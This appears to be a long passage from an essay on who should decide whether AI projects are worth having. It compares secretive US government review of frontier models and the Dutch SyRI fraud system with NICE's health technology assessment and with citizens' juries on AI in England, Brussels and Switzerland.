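OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor's models off the market. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got early access.

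These events support part of the case for governments. No committee or citizens' jury could have withdrawn two models from the whole market within a day, and if the models were as dangerous as officials feared, it was useful that somebody could. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly. But officials were judging danger. The order's benchmark covers hacking, and the order doesn't require anyone to consider how much good a model would do. Benefit is involved only in the choice of partners, since a hospital or bank with early access can repair its software before attackers get the same tools. The public can't see how officials make this important choice.

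The White House finished the detailed framework around the beginning of August and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In a letter seen by Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its publication. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and explains its case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

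The government replied to Protect Democracy on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides. In its letter, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

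There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, developers could tune a model to score just below it, and hostile governments would learn what American officials worry about. But the government could keep the threshold secret and still publish who decides, under what law, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

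The government's legal authority to require licenses is also doubtful. A Just Security analysis of the June order argued that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Perhaps this is why the framework is voluntary. A company can challenge a formal refusal in court, but it has little to challenge once it has agreed to a request. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that any administration able to hold up a model's revenue could extract concessions from the developer, including on the model's output.

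Competence is another problem. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the result an "almost vibes-based system". He served the other party, so readers might discount his criticism a little, but nobody outside the government can show he is wrong without the framework.

### How SyRI fared in court

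The Dutch government also kept its fraud-detection system, SyRI, secret, and a court examined the government's reasons for the secrecy. SyRI had ordinary democratic backing, since Parliament had passed the law that authorised it and elected ministers were responsible for it.

The state claimed that fraud drains public money and weakens support for the welfare system, so detecting it serves everyone. It added that SyRI only compared records that public bodies already held, and that a flag led to an investigation by officials, not directly to a penalty.

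The court in The Hague that stopped SyRI in 2020 accepted this aim as legitimate. It asked whether the system struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life, and held that a state that adopts a new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right. The judges gave several reasons for deciding that the law authorising SyRI had failed:

- The state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor anyone else could check how SyRI worked. The judges could not even verify the state's own description of it.
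- The law did not require anyone to tell residents that the system had analysed their data, which made it hard for them to defend themselves.
- Since the state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered to have problems, the system might have discriminated against poor people or immigrants, and the secrecy made this impossible to rule out.
- The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, with too little to ensure that officials used only what they needed.
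- Nobody independent had to review a project before it started. Public bodies that wanted to use SyRI applied to the minister, who took advice from a group made up of bodies with a part in such projects.

Judges are part of the state, they stopped the system, and the government did not appeal, so a defender of government could say that this episode shows the state correcting itself. But the correction took more than five years and a lawsuit by civil society organisations. The court also did not decide whether SyRI was worth having, and it would have had little evidence on that question. By Züger and Asghari's account, SyRI did not succeed in detecting fraud, yet neither ministers nor parliament had ended it on that ground before the court stopped it.

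Malgieri and Pasquale's procedure would probably have caught some of these failings before SyRI started. The ministry would have had to justify the system to a licensing authority and publish at least a summary. But a licensing authority that answered to the same ministers might have approved it anyway, so the proposal works best if the authority is independent of the government.

### A judge in its own cause

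An old principle of law holds that nobody should judge their own case, and governments that promote AI often seem to break it. The American order that set up the review of new models also makes it national policy to promote AI innovation. The British government estimates how many data centres the country needs and can also decide whether to approve one. Even an honest minister who has announced an AI programme will find it hard to conclude that it isn't worth having. Malgieri and Pasquale add that jobs and growth are much easier to count than discrimination or disinformation, so even a fair-minded government will tend towards approval.

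A government can also favour its allies. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the opposition. He offers no evidence that this has happened, though secret rules would make it hard to find out. He still wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

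The best reply to this objection is that voters can remove a government that judges badly, but not a developer, an expert body or a jury. Elections do change AI policy. Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI and repealed it after he won. Opposition parties also have a strong incentive to find and publicise a government's bad decisions, while a company's own board has less reason to expose the company's.

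But an election is a blunt way to judge a single project, because voters choose between whole programmes. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over another scandal, in which tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Two months later the four coalition parties together won a majority again, and they later formed the next government. Voters hadn't necessarily forgiven them, since they were also voting on the pandemic, housing and other issues. The people SyRI singled out lived in a few poor neighbourhoods, so they could not have changed the result of a national election on their own.

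Voters also need to know what the government has decided. The Trump administration sent its letter withholding the framework on 30 October 2026, four days before Americans elected a new Congress, which could give the review a basis in law. Voters who wanted to consider the review had little official material to read apart from the June order.

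## The case for an independent body that weighs evidence, as in health care

Health systems have long had the same difficulty judging new drugs that voters now have judging AI projects. The manufacturer has a strong incentive to believe its drug is worth buying, a minister who refuses it has to answer to patients, and few citizens can evaluate a clinical trial. Many countries leave the decision about whether a drug is worth buying to a separate body for health technology assessment (HTA), such as NICE in England.

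NICE is a public body, and the health secretary can direct it to assess particular treatments. But independent committees make the recommendations, and NICE's staff take no part in the decision. When a committee approves a treatment through a technology appraisal, the usual procedure for medicines, the NHS normally has to make it available within three months.

### How NICE reaches a verdict

NICE's *The scope* and NICE's *Developing the guidance*, two chapters of its manual, describe the procedure. For a new medicine it runs roughly like this:

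1. Scoping. NICE drafts the question that the appraisal will answer: which patients, which outcomes and which costs. The company, patient groups, doctors' organisations and makers of rival products normally have 28 days to comment.
2. Choice of comparator. The scope lists the alternatives to the new drug, which are the treatments already established in the NHS. These can include a cheap generic drug, or even a drug without approval for the condition if doctors commonly use it.
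3. Company submission. The company has 56 days to send its evidence. This usually includes an economic model, often a spreadsheet, which estimates what the drug will cost and how much health it will produce.
4. Independent critique. An external assessment group, usually based at a university, looks for weaknesses in the submission. It can change the company's model to see whether the result survives.
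5. Committee. The committee questions the company, the assessors, clinical experts and patients, mostly in public. It then asks everyone but NICE's staff to leave and agrees its recommendation, normally by consensus.
6. Public consultation. If the draft is a refusal, or restricts the drug more than the company and the experts proposed, NICE publishes it and takes comments for 28 days. The committee then usually meets again. A plain approval normally skips this step.
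7. Recommendation. The committee can approve the drug for everyone it is licensed for or only for some patients. It can also allow the drug for a limited period while more evidence comes in, confine it to research, or refuse it.
8. Appeal. The organisations that took part have 15 working days to appeal.

Most AI products go through a lighter procedure for devices, diagnostics and software, which NICE calls HealthTech. NICE sends their makers specific questions instead of asking for a full submission because, according to its 2025 board paper, they are often small firms with little experience of HTA. The external group then assesses the products itself, using published studies and whatever the companies supply. A company can't stop the assessment by refusing to answer, although refusing may count against its product.

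### What a year of health costs

NICE compares treatments for different illnesses by converting their effects into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One year in full health is one QALY, and a year at half of full health is half a QALY. A drug that gives someone four more years at half of full health therefore provides two QALYs.

The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it gains, both measured against the comparator:

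(cost of the new treatment − cost of the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the new treatment − QALYs with the comparator)

NICE uses opportunity cost to decide whether a ratio is good enough. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new treatment has to come out of something else, and the opportunity cost is the health that other patients lose as a result. Ideally, NICE would know which services the NHS would cut and how many QALYs those services produce. In its manual, last updated in March 2026, NICE (2022) acknowledges that it doesn't have this information for every service, so it uses a cost-effectiveness threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

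A hypothetical AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency is used on 10,000 patients and costs £600,000 more than current practice, or £60 each. The patients gain 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in total, perhaps because nurses spot ten serious infections sooner and each of those ten patients gains two healthy years. The extra cost is £600,000 divided by 20, or £30,000 per QALY.

If the NHS can buy a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the same £600,000 would buy 24 QALYs. The tool gains only 20, so patients as a whole would lose four, and the NHS should not buy it. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, the money would buy only about 17, so the tool gains about three more. NICE calls this difference the net health benefit. When a committee gives extra weight to some patients' gains, for example because their illness is severe, NICE asks in its manual for the net health benefit at both £25,000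 and £35,000, with and without the extra weight.

The tool does the same thing in both cases, so a better trial of it wouldn't settle the matter. Part of the disagreement is factual, since economists could in principle find out what the NHS gets for its next £25,000. The rest is about values. NICE will accept up to £100,000 per QALY for highly specialised treatments, mostly for very rare diseases, because people decided it was fair to pay more for them. No trial could show that a healthy year is worth four times as much to someone with a rare disease as to someone with a common one.

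NICE's committees are therefore meant to use judgement, and the manual sets out where. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally goes by the ratio if it trusts the numbers. Above £25,000, it must also consider how certain the ratio is, whether the treatment has benefits that QALYs don't capture, and how it affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case has to get stronger as the ratio rises. A committee might approve the triage tool at £30,000 because it shortens waits in the poorest areas, or refuse it because the 20 QALYs come from one small study. It could defend either decision only if it explained its reasons.

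### Appeals and the Eisai case

NICE's *Making an appeal* lists three grounds for challenging a recommendation: NICE acted unfairly, it exceeded its powers, or the recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence. To meet the third, the recommendation has to be "obviously and unarguably wrong, illogical", and disagreeing with the committee isn't enough. An appeal panel doesn't rehear the case or accept new data, so someone with new data has to ask NICE to review its guidance instead.

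Even so, appeals succeed fairly often. *When The Outcome of An Appraisal Is Not Nice*, a 2017 review, found that panels had dismissed 42 appeals entirely and upheld 33 on at least one ground. Manufacturers appealed most often and usually argued that the recommendation was unreasonable, but they were most likely to win when they argued that the process was unfair.

The most important case about fairness was also the first court case against NICE. NICE had recommended a group of Alzheimer's drugs only for patients with moderately severe dementia, which excluded most patients. Eisai, which made one of the drugs, challenged the recommendation in 2007. NICE had based it partly on an economic model but had given Eisai only a read-only copy, so Eisai couldn't change an assumption, such as how long the drug keeps working, and see how the cost-effectiveness ratio changed.

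The High Court thought that Eisai had enough information to make its case, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Syrett's (2010) *Health technology appraisal and the courts*, the judges held that nobody could assess the model's reliability without a working version, so fairness required NICE to release one. Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* draws the wider lesson that administrative inconvenience should not usually outweigh fairness. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that NICE had to give the working model to every organisation it had consulted, and that they had 42 days to test it and respond.

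The court decided that a company must be able to test the calculation that NICE uses against it. It didn't decide that the NHS should pay for the drug. Two later cases helped to define the right to test NICE's calculations. In 2009 a judge ruled against NICE because it had not tried hard enough to get permission to release an osteoporosis drug model that it had promised to keep confidential. Later that year Bristol-Myers Squibb lost a similar case over an arthritis drug. NICE had modified the company's model and hadn't shared the new version, but the company could still make its case by rerunning the original with different assumptions.

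NICE now offers the working model to stakeholders who ask for it in writing. They must keep it confidential, use it only to test its reliability, and delete it when NICE publishes its final guidance. This would be a useful precedent for AI, where developers often object that outside scrutiny would expose their trade secrets.

However, the right to appeal doesn't cover most of the AI products that NICE has assessed. It applies only to technology appraisals and the procedure for highly specialised treatments. For HealthTech guidance, NICE has a different "resolution process".

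### NICE's record on AI products

NICE has assessed the benefits of more AI products than almost any other public body, and it has seldom simply approved or rejected one. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, in *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*, counted 236 digital products, including phone apps and websites as well as AI, in 33 evaluations between 2010 and 2026. NICE recommended at least some of the products in 23 of the 27 evaluations it had finished, either conditionally or for routine use. But 28 of the 33 evaluations followed the procedure for products with early-stage evidence, so most of the approvals were probably conditional.

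In 2025, Leonard, Warttig and Gildea found 16 NICE documents on products that use AI, five of them still in preparation (*Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*). In ten of the 16, NICE restricted the AI to research because there was too little evidence. NICE also declined to recommend software that finds and measures lung nodules on CT scans.

These two counts are hard to reconcile. Harmala and colleagues work for NICE, and they count an evaluation as positive if even one product gets conditional access. Leonard and colleagues looked only at AI and wrote a year earlier. They may also have counted as "research" the cases in which NICE lets hospitals use a product while they collect evidence. NICE had already allowed this for several AI products.

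*Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) gives three examples of conditional approval: three programs that help doctors read brain scans after a suspected stroke; DERM, which assesses skin lesions that might be cancer; and five programs that analyse colonoscopy video and alert the doctor to possible polyps, which can turn into bowel cancer. Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer* says hospitals may use the colonoscopy programs for four years while they gather evidence. Its *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI* says hospitals may also use four programs for two years to look for fractures on X-rays, as long as the medicines and devices regulator approves them.

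A conditional approval means much less than a full one. According to *Early health technology assessment*, committees reviewing early-stage products decide whether it is plausible that the benefits outweigh the harms, not whether the product works or is good value. They then publish a plan for finding out. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers who assess products for NICE, stresses that these approvals are temporary and depend on new evidence. The 23 positive verdicts out of 27 therefore don't prove that AI in health care usually benefits patients, because in most cases NICE has said only that it might.

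NICE most often lacked evidence of effectiveness. Harmala and colleagues found that this was an essential gap in 15 evaluations, either because nobody had compared the product with normal care or because nobody had followed patients for long enough. AI companies often report accuracy instead, but a program could find more polyps than a doctor without preventing any more cancers if the extra polyps were harmless.

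Economic studies of medical AI have also been badly reported. NICE staff identified poor data, authors with conflicts of interest and unclear descriptions of what the AI did, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE trumpets new standard for health AI evaluations*. The response was CHEERS-AI, which extends a general 2022 health economics checklist to cover what these studies should report. Among other things, authors should explain how the AI was developed and on what data, whether it continues to learn, and whether a health worker keeps the final decision. CHEERS-AI is a standard for reporting, so a study that follows it perfectly could still find that the product is a waste of money, but the finding would be easier to check.

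Software also changes faster than drugs. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, a report NICE commissioned, give the example of an AI assistant inside a hospital's patient records. Its maker can update it remotely and often, so the product hospitals use may no longer be the one NICE assessed. They recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version and use of a product, and state in advance which changes would trigger a new review.

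### Copying the model outside health care

The most valuable practice other fields could copy from NICE is to decide what a treatment will be compared with before anyone debates its benefit. The EU's AI Act leaves out this step.

If a body like NICE had assessed SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, before the government used it, the body would have compared it with an alternative, probably ordinary inspections. The ministry would have had to report how many of the households that SyRI flagged had committed fraud, and how many innocent ones inspectors had visited. If the ministry had no such figures, the body could have approved a small trial to collect them. The ministry could still have kept its risk model secret from the public, since NICE's committees discuss confidential data in private and remove it from published papers.

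Conditional approval also answers the developers' argument that nobody can prove a new system's benefits before people use it. The body can name the missing evidence, let people use the system for a few years and then decide again. NICE's appraisal manual allows a HealthTech product only one such period for any given use, so a company can't keep a failing product in use through repeated pilots.

Claims of benefit sometimes fail under this kind of scrutiny. *Assessment of medical device features in health technology assessment* (Pearson, Andrusjaka and colleagues, 2025) covers 68 NICE evaluations of medical devices, each of which tested claims about the benefit to patients or the health system. In 22 of them, NICE didn't recommend the device even in part.

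Such a body can also defend projects that look bad at first. A council chatbot that answers questions slightly worse than staff did might still be worth having if the council can do more good with the money it saves. NICE applies the same £25,000 to £35,000 range to treatments that are slightly worse than the comparator but cost less. A treatment that loses two QALYs but saves £100,000 saves £50,000 for each QALY lost, and the NHS could use that money to gain more health than it gave up.

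Elected politicians can still have the final say over an independent body. In New Zealand, the drug-buying agency Pharmac declined to fund a 12-month course of the breast cancer drug Herceptin, but agreed to fund nine weeks. Patients sued, and a court ordered Pharmac to consult the public about the longer course. After more than 300 responses, Pharmac kept to its decision because it found no evidence that 12 months worked better than nine weeks. A new government then funded the 12 months, as it had promised before the election. Whether or not the government was right, the public could see that it was overruling Pharmac, and why. The White House reviews AI models under a secret framework, which hides whether it is overruling the evidence and its reasons for doing so.

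This approach fits best where a public body spends public money, as when a welfare agency buys a fraud-detection system or a school system buys an AI tutor. In those cases, as in the NHS, someone can identify what else the money could buy. The approach fits less well when consumers buy a product with their own money, and it is unclear whether it would work for a general-purpose AI model. The Blyth data centre is somewhere in between. Private investors would pay for it, but assessors could still ask who else might use its grid connection.

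### What the numbers leave out

A common objection to health technology assessment is that it favours whatever people can count. If an AI tool saves ten lives but makes patients feel that no one is listening to them, the calculation may include only the lives saved. NICE normally counts only the costs that fall on the NHS and social care services, so a tool that saves nurses' time by making families do more at home could look better than it is.

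NICE can reply that its committees do consider factors the numbers don't measure, and that other agencies go further. When Canada's Drug Agency carried out its first full assessment of an AI product, a stroke-detection program called RapidAI, its expert panel considered social and ethical issues alongside clinical value and cost (Young, Lachance and colleagues, 2025, *First Comprehensive Assessment Of Artificial Intelligence At Canada’s Drug Agency*). Specialists seem to want assessments to cover such issues. In *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues asked 46 experts, nearly all European, which topics an assessment of medical AI should cover. The experts rated 48 of 65 topics as critical, and ethics came out as the most important of the nine areas in the standard European framework.

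The reply is only partly convincing, because NICE's rules make it easier for committees to act on uncounted benefits than on uncounted harms. When the ratio is above £25,000, the manual directs committees to consider benefits that QALYs miss, which can lead them to recommend an expensive product. Below £25,000, a committee that wants to refuse a product is expected to explain its doubts about the model or the certainty of the ratio. A cheap and effective tool that eroded patients' privacy would be hard to refuse on those grounds.

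This may not matter much in medicine, where regulators, courts and professional ethics deal with many of the harms, but it would matter more elsewhere. If an assessor had judged SyRI by the euros it recovered for each euro spent, a version that worked might have passed easily, regardless of its effect on residents' right to private life. An assessment body outside health would need to treat such rights as limits on what it can approve, not as costs to weigh against the benefits.

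### The values inside the method

The other objection is that HTA moves value judgements into technical choices that few people notice, rather than removing them. In the triage example, suppose that hospitals could instead hire more triage nurses, which would cost £400,000 more than current practice and gain 16 QALYs. The AI tool would cost £200,000 more than the nurses and gain only four more QALYs, or £50,000 per extra QALY. It now fails at both ends of NICE's range, although only the comparison has changed.

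NICE might never make that comparison. Its scope lists alternatives that are already established in the NHS, and hiring extra nurses doesn't count as established if few hospitals have done it. The rule makes sense for drugs, where the alternative is usually another drug. For AI projects, it would often leave out the most interesting alternative, spending the same money on people. Hill and colleagues call the choice of comparator for advanced AI "a substantive design choice, not a technical detail".

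The choice of experts matters too. Only four of the 46 people Di Bidino and colleagues surveyed were patients or patient advocates. The group rated the AI model's accuracy higher than any other single topic, but Hill and colleagues consider accuracy alone an unreliable guide to a model's effect on patients.

Outsiders have little chance of correcting such choices afterwards. Appeal panels respect any reasonable judgement by the committee, and Syrett finds that courts hardly ever interfere with expert judgement. In the osteoporosis case, the judge said he had "neither the right, still less the expertise" to review the substance of NICE's decisions. He also held that NICE need only explain its decisions well enough for a technically informed reader to understand them.

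Defenders of the method can fairly answer that ministers and chief executives also have values but, unlike NICE, don't publish them in a manual. NICE's threshold is public, so anyone can criticise it. Organisations can object to the comparator when NICE consults on the scope, before any evidence comes in. NICE has also put questions of value to a Citizens Council made up of members of the public. An open method with debatable values is better than a closed one, and I expect most critics of health technology assessment would prefer it to a minister's unexplained approval.

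But the people who can use this openness are mostly companies, professional bodies and well-organised patient groups. A resident of Blyth could read every page of a published assessment of the data centre without noticing that somebody had left out her electricity bill when defining whose costs would count.

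## The case for citizens' juries

A resident of Blyth on a citizens' jury could ask about her electricity bill while the assessors were still deciding whose costs to count. The organisers would pay her for several days, and she would discuss the evidence with people who want the jobs. Supporters of juries think a verdict reached this way has a better claim to represent the public than a minister's decision or a committee's calculation.

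### How a jury works

The German sociologist Peter Dienel and the American political scientist Ned Crosby invented the method independently. Dienel ran his first "planning cell" in 1971, according to the eulogy *Peter C. Dienel*, and Crosby ran his first citizens' jury in 1974. Crosby had the idea while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. He was worried about moral relativism, roughly the view that no moral judgement is better than any other, and decided to have randomly chosen citizens reason about an issue together, as newDemocracy's *Citizens’ Juries with Ned Crosby and Pat Benn* recounts. He learned of Dienel's nearly identical method only about ten years later. One online database lists more than 200 citizens' juries, and German organisers have run more than 350 planning cells.

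Two citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, considered AI in February 2019. Researchers in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted to know whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made them less accurate. This was the juries' charge, the question they had to answer.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe what happened. The organisers picked 18 jurors for each city from 451 applicants, so that the jurors resembled the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched them to the public's views on automated decisions, so that enthusiasts would not dominate. Each juror received £500 for five days. Some expert witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral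 account, and the jurors could question all of them. Three outsiders with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias. The jurors then worked in small groups, guided by independent facilitators, before voting anonymously and writing down their reasons.

They voted on four uses of AI. Each time they chose between a system that was less accurate than a human expert but explained itself fully, one that matched the expert and explained itself partly, and one that beat the expert and explained almost nothing. The 36 jurors voted like this:

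| Use of AI | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate, partial explanation | More accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing the risk of reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation because it would save lives and kidneys. A group in Coventry compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In the other two cases, jurors wanted people to learn how they could do better next time. They also worried that the data contained old prejudices, which people could correct only if they could see how the system reached its decisions.

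van der Veer and colleagues report the final votes but not how many jurors changed their minds. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 had said they weren't comfortable with more decisions becoming fully automated, and yet 31 of them chose the unexplained system for strokes. That suggests some movement, although the two questions are different.

The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drew on the findings in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context, which fits the juries' verdict. But nobody asked the jurors whether any of the four systems was worth having.

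### Values that experts can't settle

An engineer can measure how accurate a system is, but has no special authority on how much accuracy to give up for an explanation of its decisions. Similarly, NICE thinks its advisers are qualified to judge the science but have "no special legitimacy" to impose their own social values on the NHS. A group that resembles the population seems a fairer choice than a committee of economists to settle these questions of value.

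Jurors are also unlikely to gain or lose much from the answer. Doctors, companies and patient groups have interests in health care decisions, and *Patient and public involvement* argues that members of the public can act as neutral arbiters, like jurors in a criminal trial. This works well for a stroke-detection program, but less well for the Blyth data centre. Jurors from the town might want the jobs or dread the noise. Jurors from Cornwall would have no such interest, but they wouldn't have to live with the result. An organiser could hold a jury in each place and publish both verdicts.

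Professionals can misjudge what other people want. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that explains itself. The physicians weren't asked to give up any accuracy for explanations, so their answers are only loosely comparable with the juries'. But physicians have their own reason to want explanations, because they may have to answer for a decision that goes wrong.

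A 1997 panel on American telecommunications policy is evidence against sceptics who doubt that ordinary people can learn enough in a few days. It had 15 members from the Boston area, six of whom had never used the internet. IIED, a development research institute, reports that they called for online privacy protection, community involvement in telecommunications policy, and a share of high-tech companies' earnings for communities and non-profit organisations. Readers may disagree with some of these demands, but the panel plainly understood the subject.

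Jurors don't simply adopt what experts tell them. When NICE asked a panel of citizens whether a patient's age should affect decisions about treatment, the economist Alan Williams told them that the NHS would have to favour the young if it wanted to make people's lifetime health more equal. Williams reckoned afterwards that he had convinced about a third of the panel.

### NICE's Citizens Council

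Williams was speaking to the Citizens Council, which NICE set up in 2002 and which is probably the longest trial of the jury method in Britain. About 35,000 people enquired about its 30 places. Members received £150 a day, and at first they met twice a year to hear experts and discuss a question from NICE. NICE didn't want them to second-guess the committees that assess particular treatments, so it asked only general questions. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported that patients had attacked the plan as a "toothless tiger".

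NICE put the Council's conclusions into *Social Value Judgements*, a guide for its committees. Haslam (2016), then NICE's chair, explains in his talk *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* that the board decided how to use each of the Council's reports.

The board sometimes decided against the Council, as it did over the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger, whatever the cost. The Council voted by 21 to 6 that the NHS should sometimes spend more on people in desperate circumstances than a purely utilitarian calculation would justify, and most members felt that society would be diminished if it never did so. NICE rejected this advice in 2008, according to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. It did so because of the opportunity cost and because its committees could already make exceptions.

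NICE's decisions have since come closer to the Council's view than its stated policy has. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, examined NICE's programme for very rare diseases, which accepted costs of up to £300,000 per QALY for drugs that brought very large gains. NICE had recommended all 13 drugs it had assessed under this programme. Charlton concludes that these decisions are consistent with the rule of rescue, which NICE still says it cannot apply, and that NICE has not fully explained what else would justify them.

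The Council's last report is dated November 2015. *Social Value Judgements* did not change after 2008, although Haslam said in 2016 that NICE was using the Council's latest findings to update it. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's policies from 1999 to 2018, found that fixed rules had gradually replaced the general principles that the Council had helped to develop. In 2009, after protests over cancer drugs, NICE introduced a rule that gave extra weight to drugs that extend the lives of terminally ill patients, but it never offered evidence or theory for the rule's criteria.

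Tony Culyer, who sat on NICE's board, later recalled that the Council had hardly ever changed the board's decisions, but that it was reassuring when the members agreed with them. Since 2021 NICE has held workshops called NICE Listens, with a new group of people for each topic. The first three had 28, 23 and 56 participants, and discussed health inequalities, environmental sustainability and how NICE should choose what to assess. As before, NICE uses the recommendations to inform its own decisions.

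### Sharing out electricity in Brussels

A newer jury considered who should get electricity when there isn't enough, a question close to the one Blyth raises. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, June 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents on an AI system that would share out power during a brownout, a partial failure of supply. The system did not exist, and the jurors' task was to decide what rules it should follow.

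The organisers found 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns and drew 20 by weighted lottery. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. Each session took eight hours of a weekend. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence. The jurors wrote short stories about the best or worst future the system might bring and illustrated them with an image generator. In one exercise they had to choose which of two invented types of household should have priority.

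The jurors agreed on seven principles. The system must guarantee everyone's primary needs, redistribute power in favour of disadvantaged people, and not cut anyone off without first checking their situation. The other four cover biased data, privacy, access to the algorithms in plain language, and people's objections. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that these principles resemble the abstract lists that expert bodies already produce. The jurors had kept asking what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, and nobody could tell them.

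The organisers surveyed the jurors before and after, but the paper does not report whether their views changed. It also does not report that any developer or public authority has adopted the principles, which is unsurprising because there was no system to apply them to.

### Twenty proposals from Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a larger exercise with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the organizers chose the members. The Swiss statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. At those addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organizers chose 40 of the 177 by weighted lottery.

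Unlike the Brussels jurors, the members chose their own topics. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, reduced eight groups of issues to five, and approved 20 proposals on the last day. They want a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit good practice, a label for human-made works, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also want limits on how far AI can decide in people's place.

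In the survey beforehand, 37% of the 734 respondents felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative. After the four days, 39 of the 40 members filled in an exit questionnaire, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than at the start, a statistically significant shift. They did not want less regulation than before, so they seem to have become more positive about AI without becoming less cautious.

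The EPFL AI Center says it will publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into future debates. It held the assembly on its own initiative, so no minister has to reply.

### Can 40 people stand for a country?

A small jury can misrepresent public opinion by chance. If the public were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a randomly drawn jury of 18 would split at least two to one almost a quarter of the time. The English organisers ran two identical juries partly to guard against this. The juries voted alike on three of the four uses of AI, but not on shortlisting job applicants. Manchester's jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. With only the Coventry jury, the organisers could have reported a clear public preference.

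Another problem is that jurors are volunteers. Only 2.5% of the people who received the Swiss letter were willing and able to attend. These volunteers were more likely than the survey's respondents to have a degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7% against 11%). The weighted lottery reduced the share of graduates to 38% and raised the share on the right to 8%. But a lottery can't select people who had no interest in AI and didn't respond. Jurors can also drop out, as more than half of those selected in Brussels did.

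Defenders reply that a jury shows what people might think once they have heard the evidence, and why, whereas a poll measures what they think now. They add that a good reason is still good if only nine people gave it. This is a fair defence of the jury's reasons, but it doesn't justify a sponsor announcing that "the public" prefers something because 20 people voted for it.

Organisers can reduce the problem by repeating the jury. In Germany, they have run as many as 24 planning cells on one project. They can also compare a jury with a survey. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes surveys on much the same trade-off, and the finding in its title fits the English juries' medical votes better than their votes on reoffending.

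### Who writes the question

Whoever pays for a jury usually writes its instructions, which can settle a good deal before anyone deliberates. In Brussels, the organisers told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should share out the electricity at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary", a question that has to be answered to judge whether a project is worth having. Company-run consultations have the same fault, and well-meaning universities don't avoid it.

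The choice of witnesses matters too. In the English juries, a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker spoke about the medical systems. For the other two systems, the witnesses were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems, rather than rejected applicants or suspects. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes, so it could explain part of the gap between medicine and policing.

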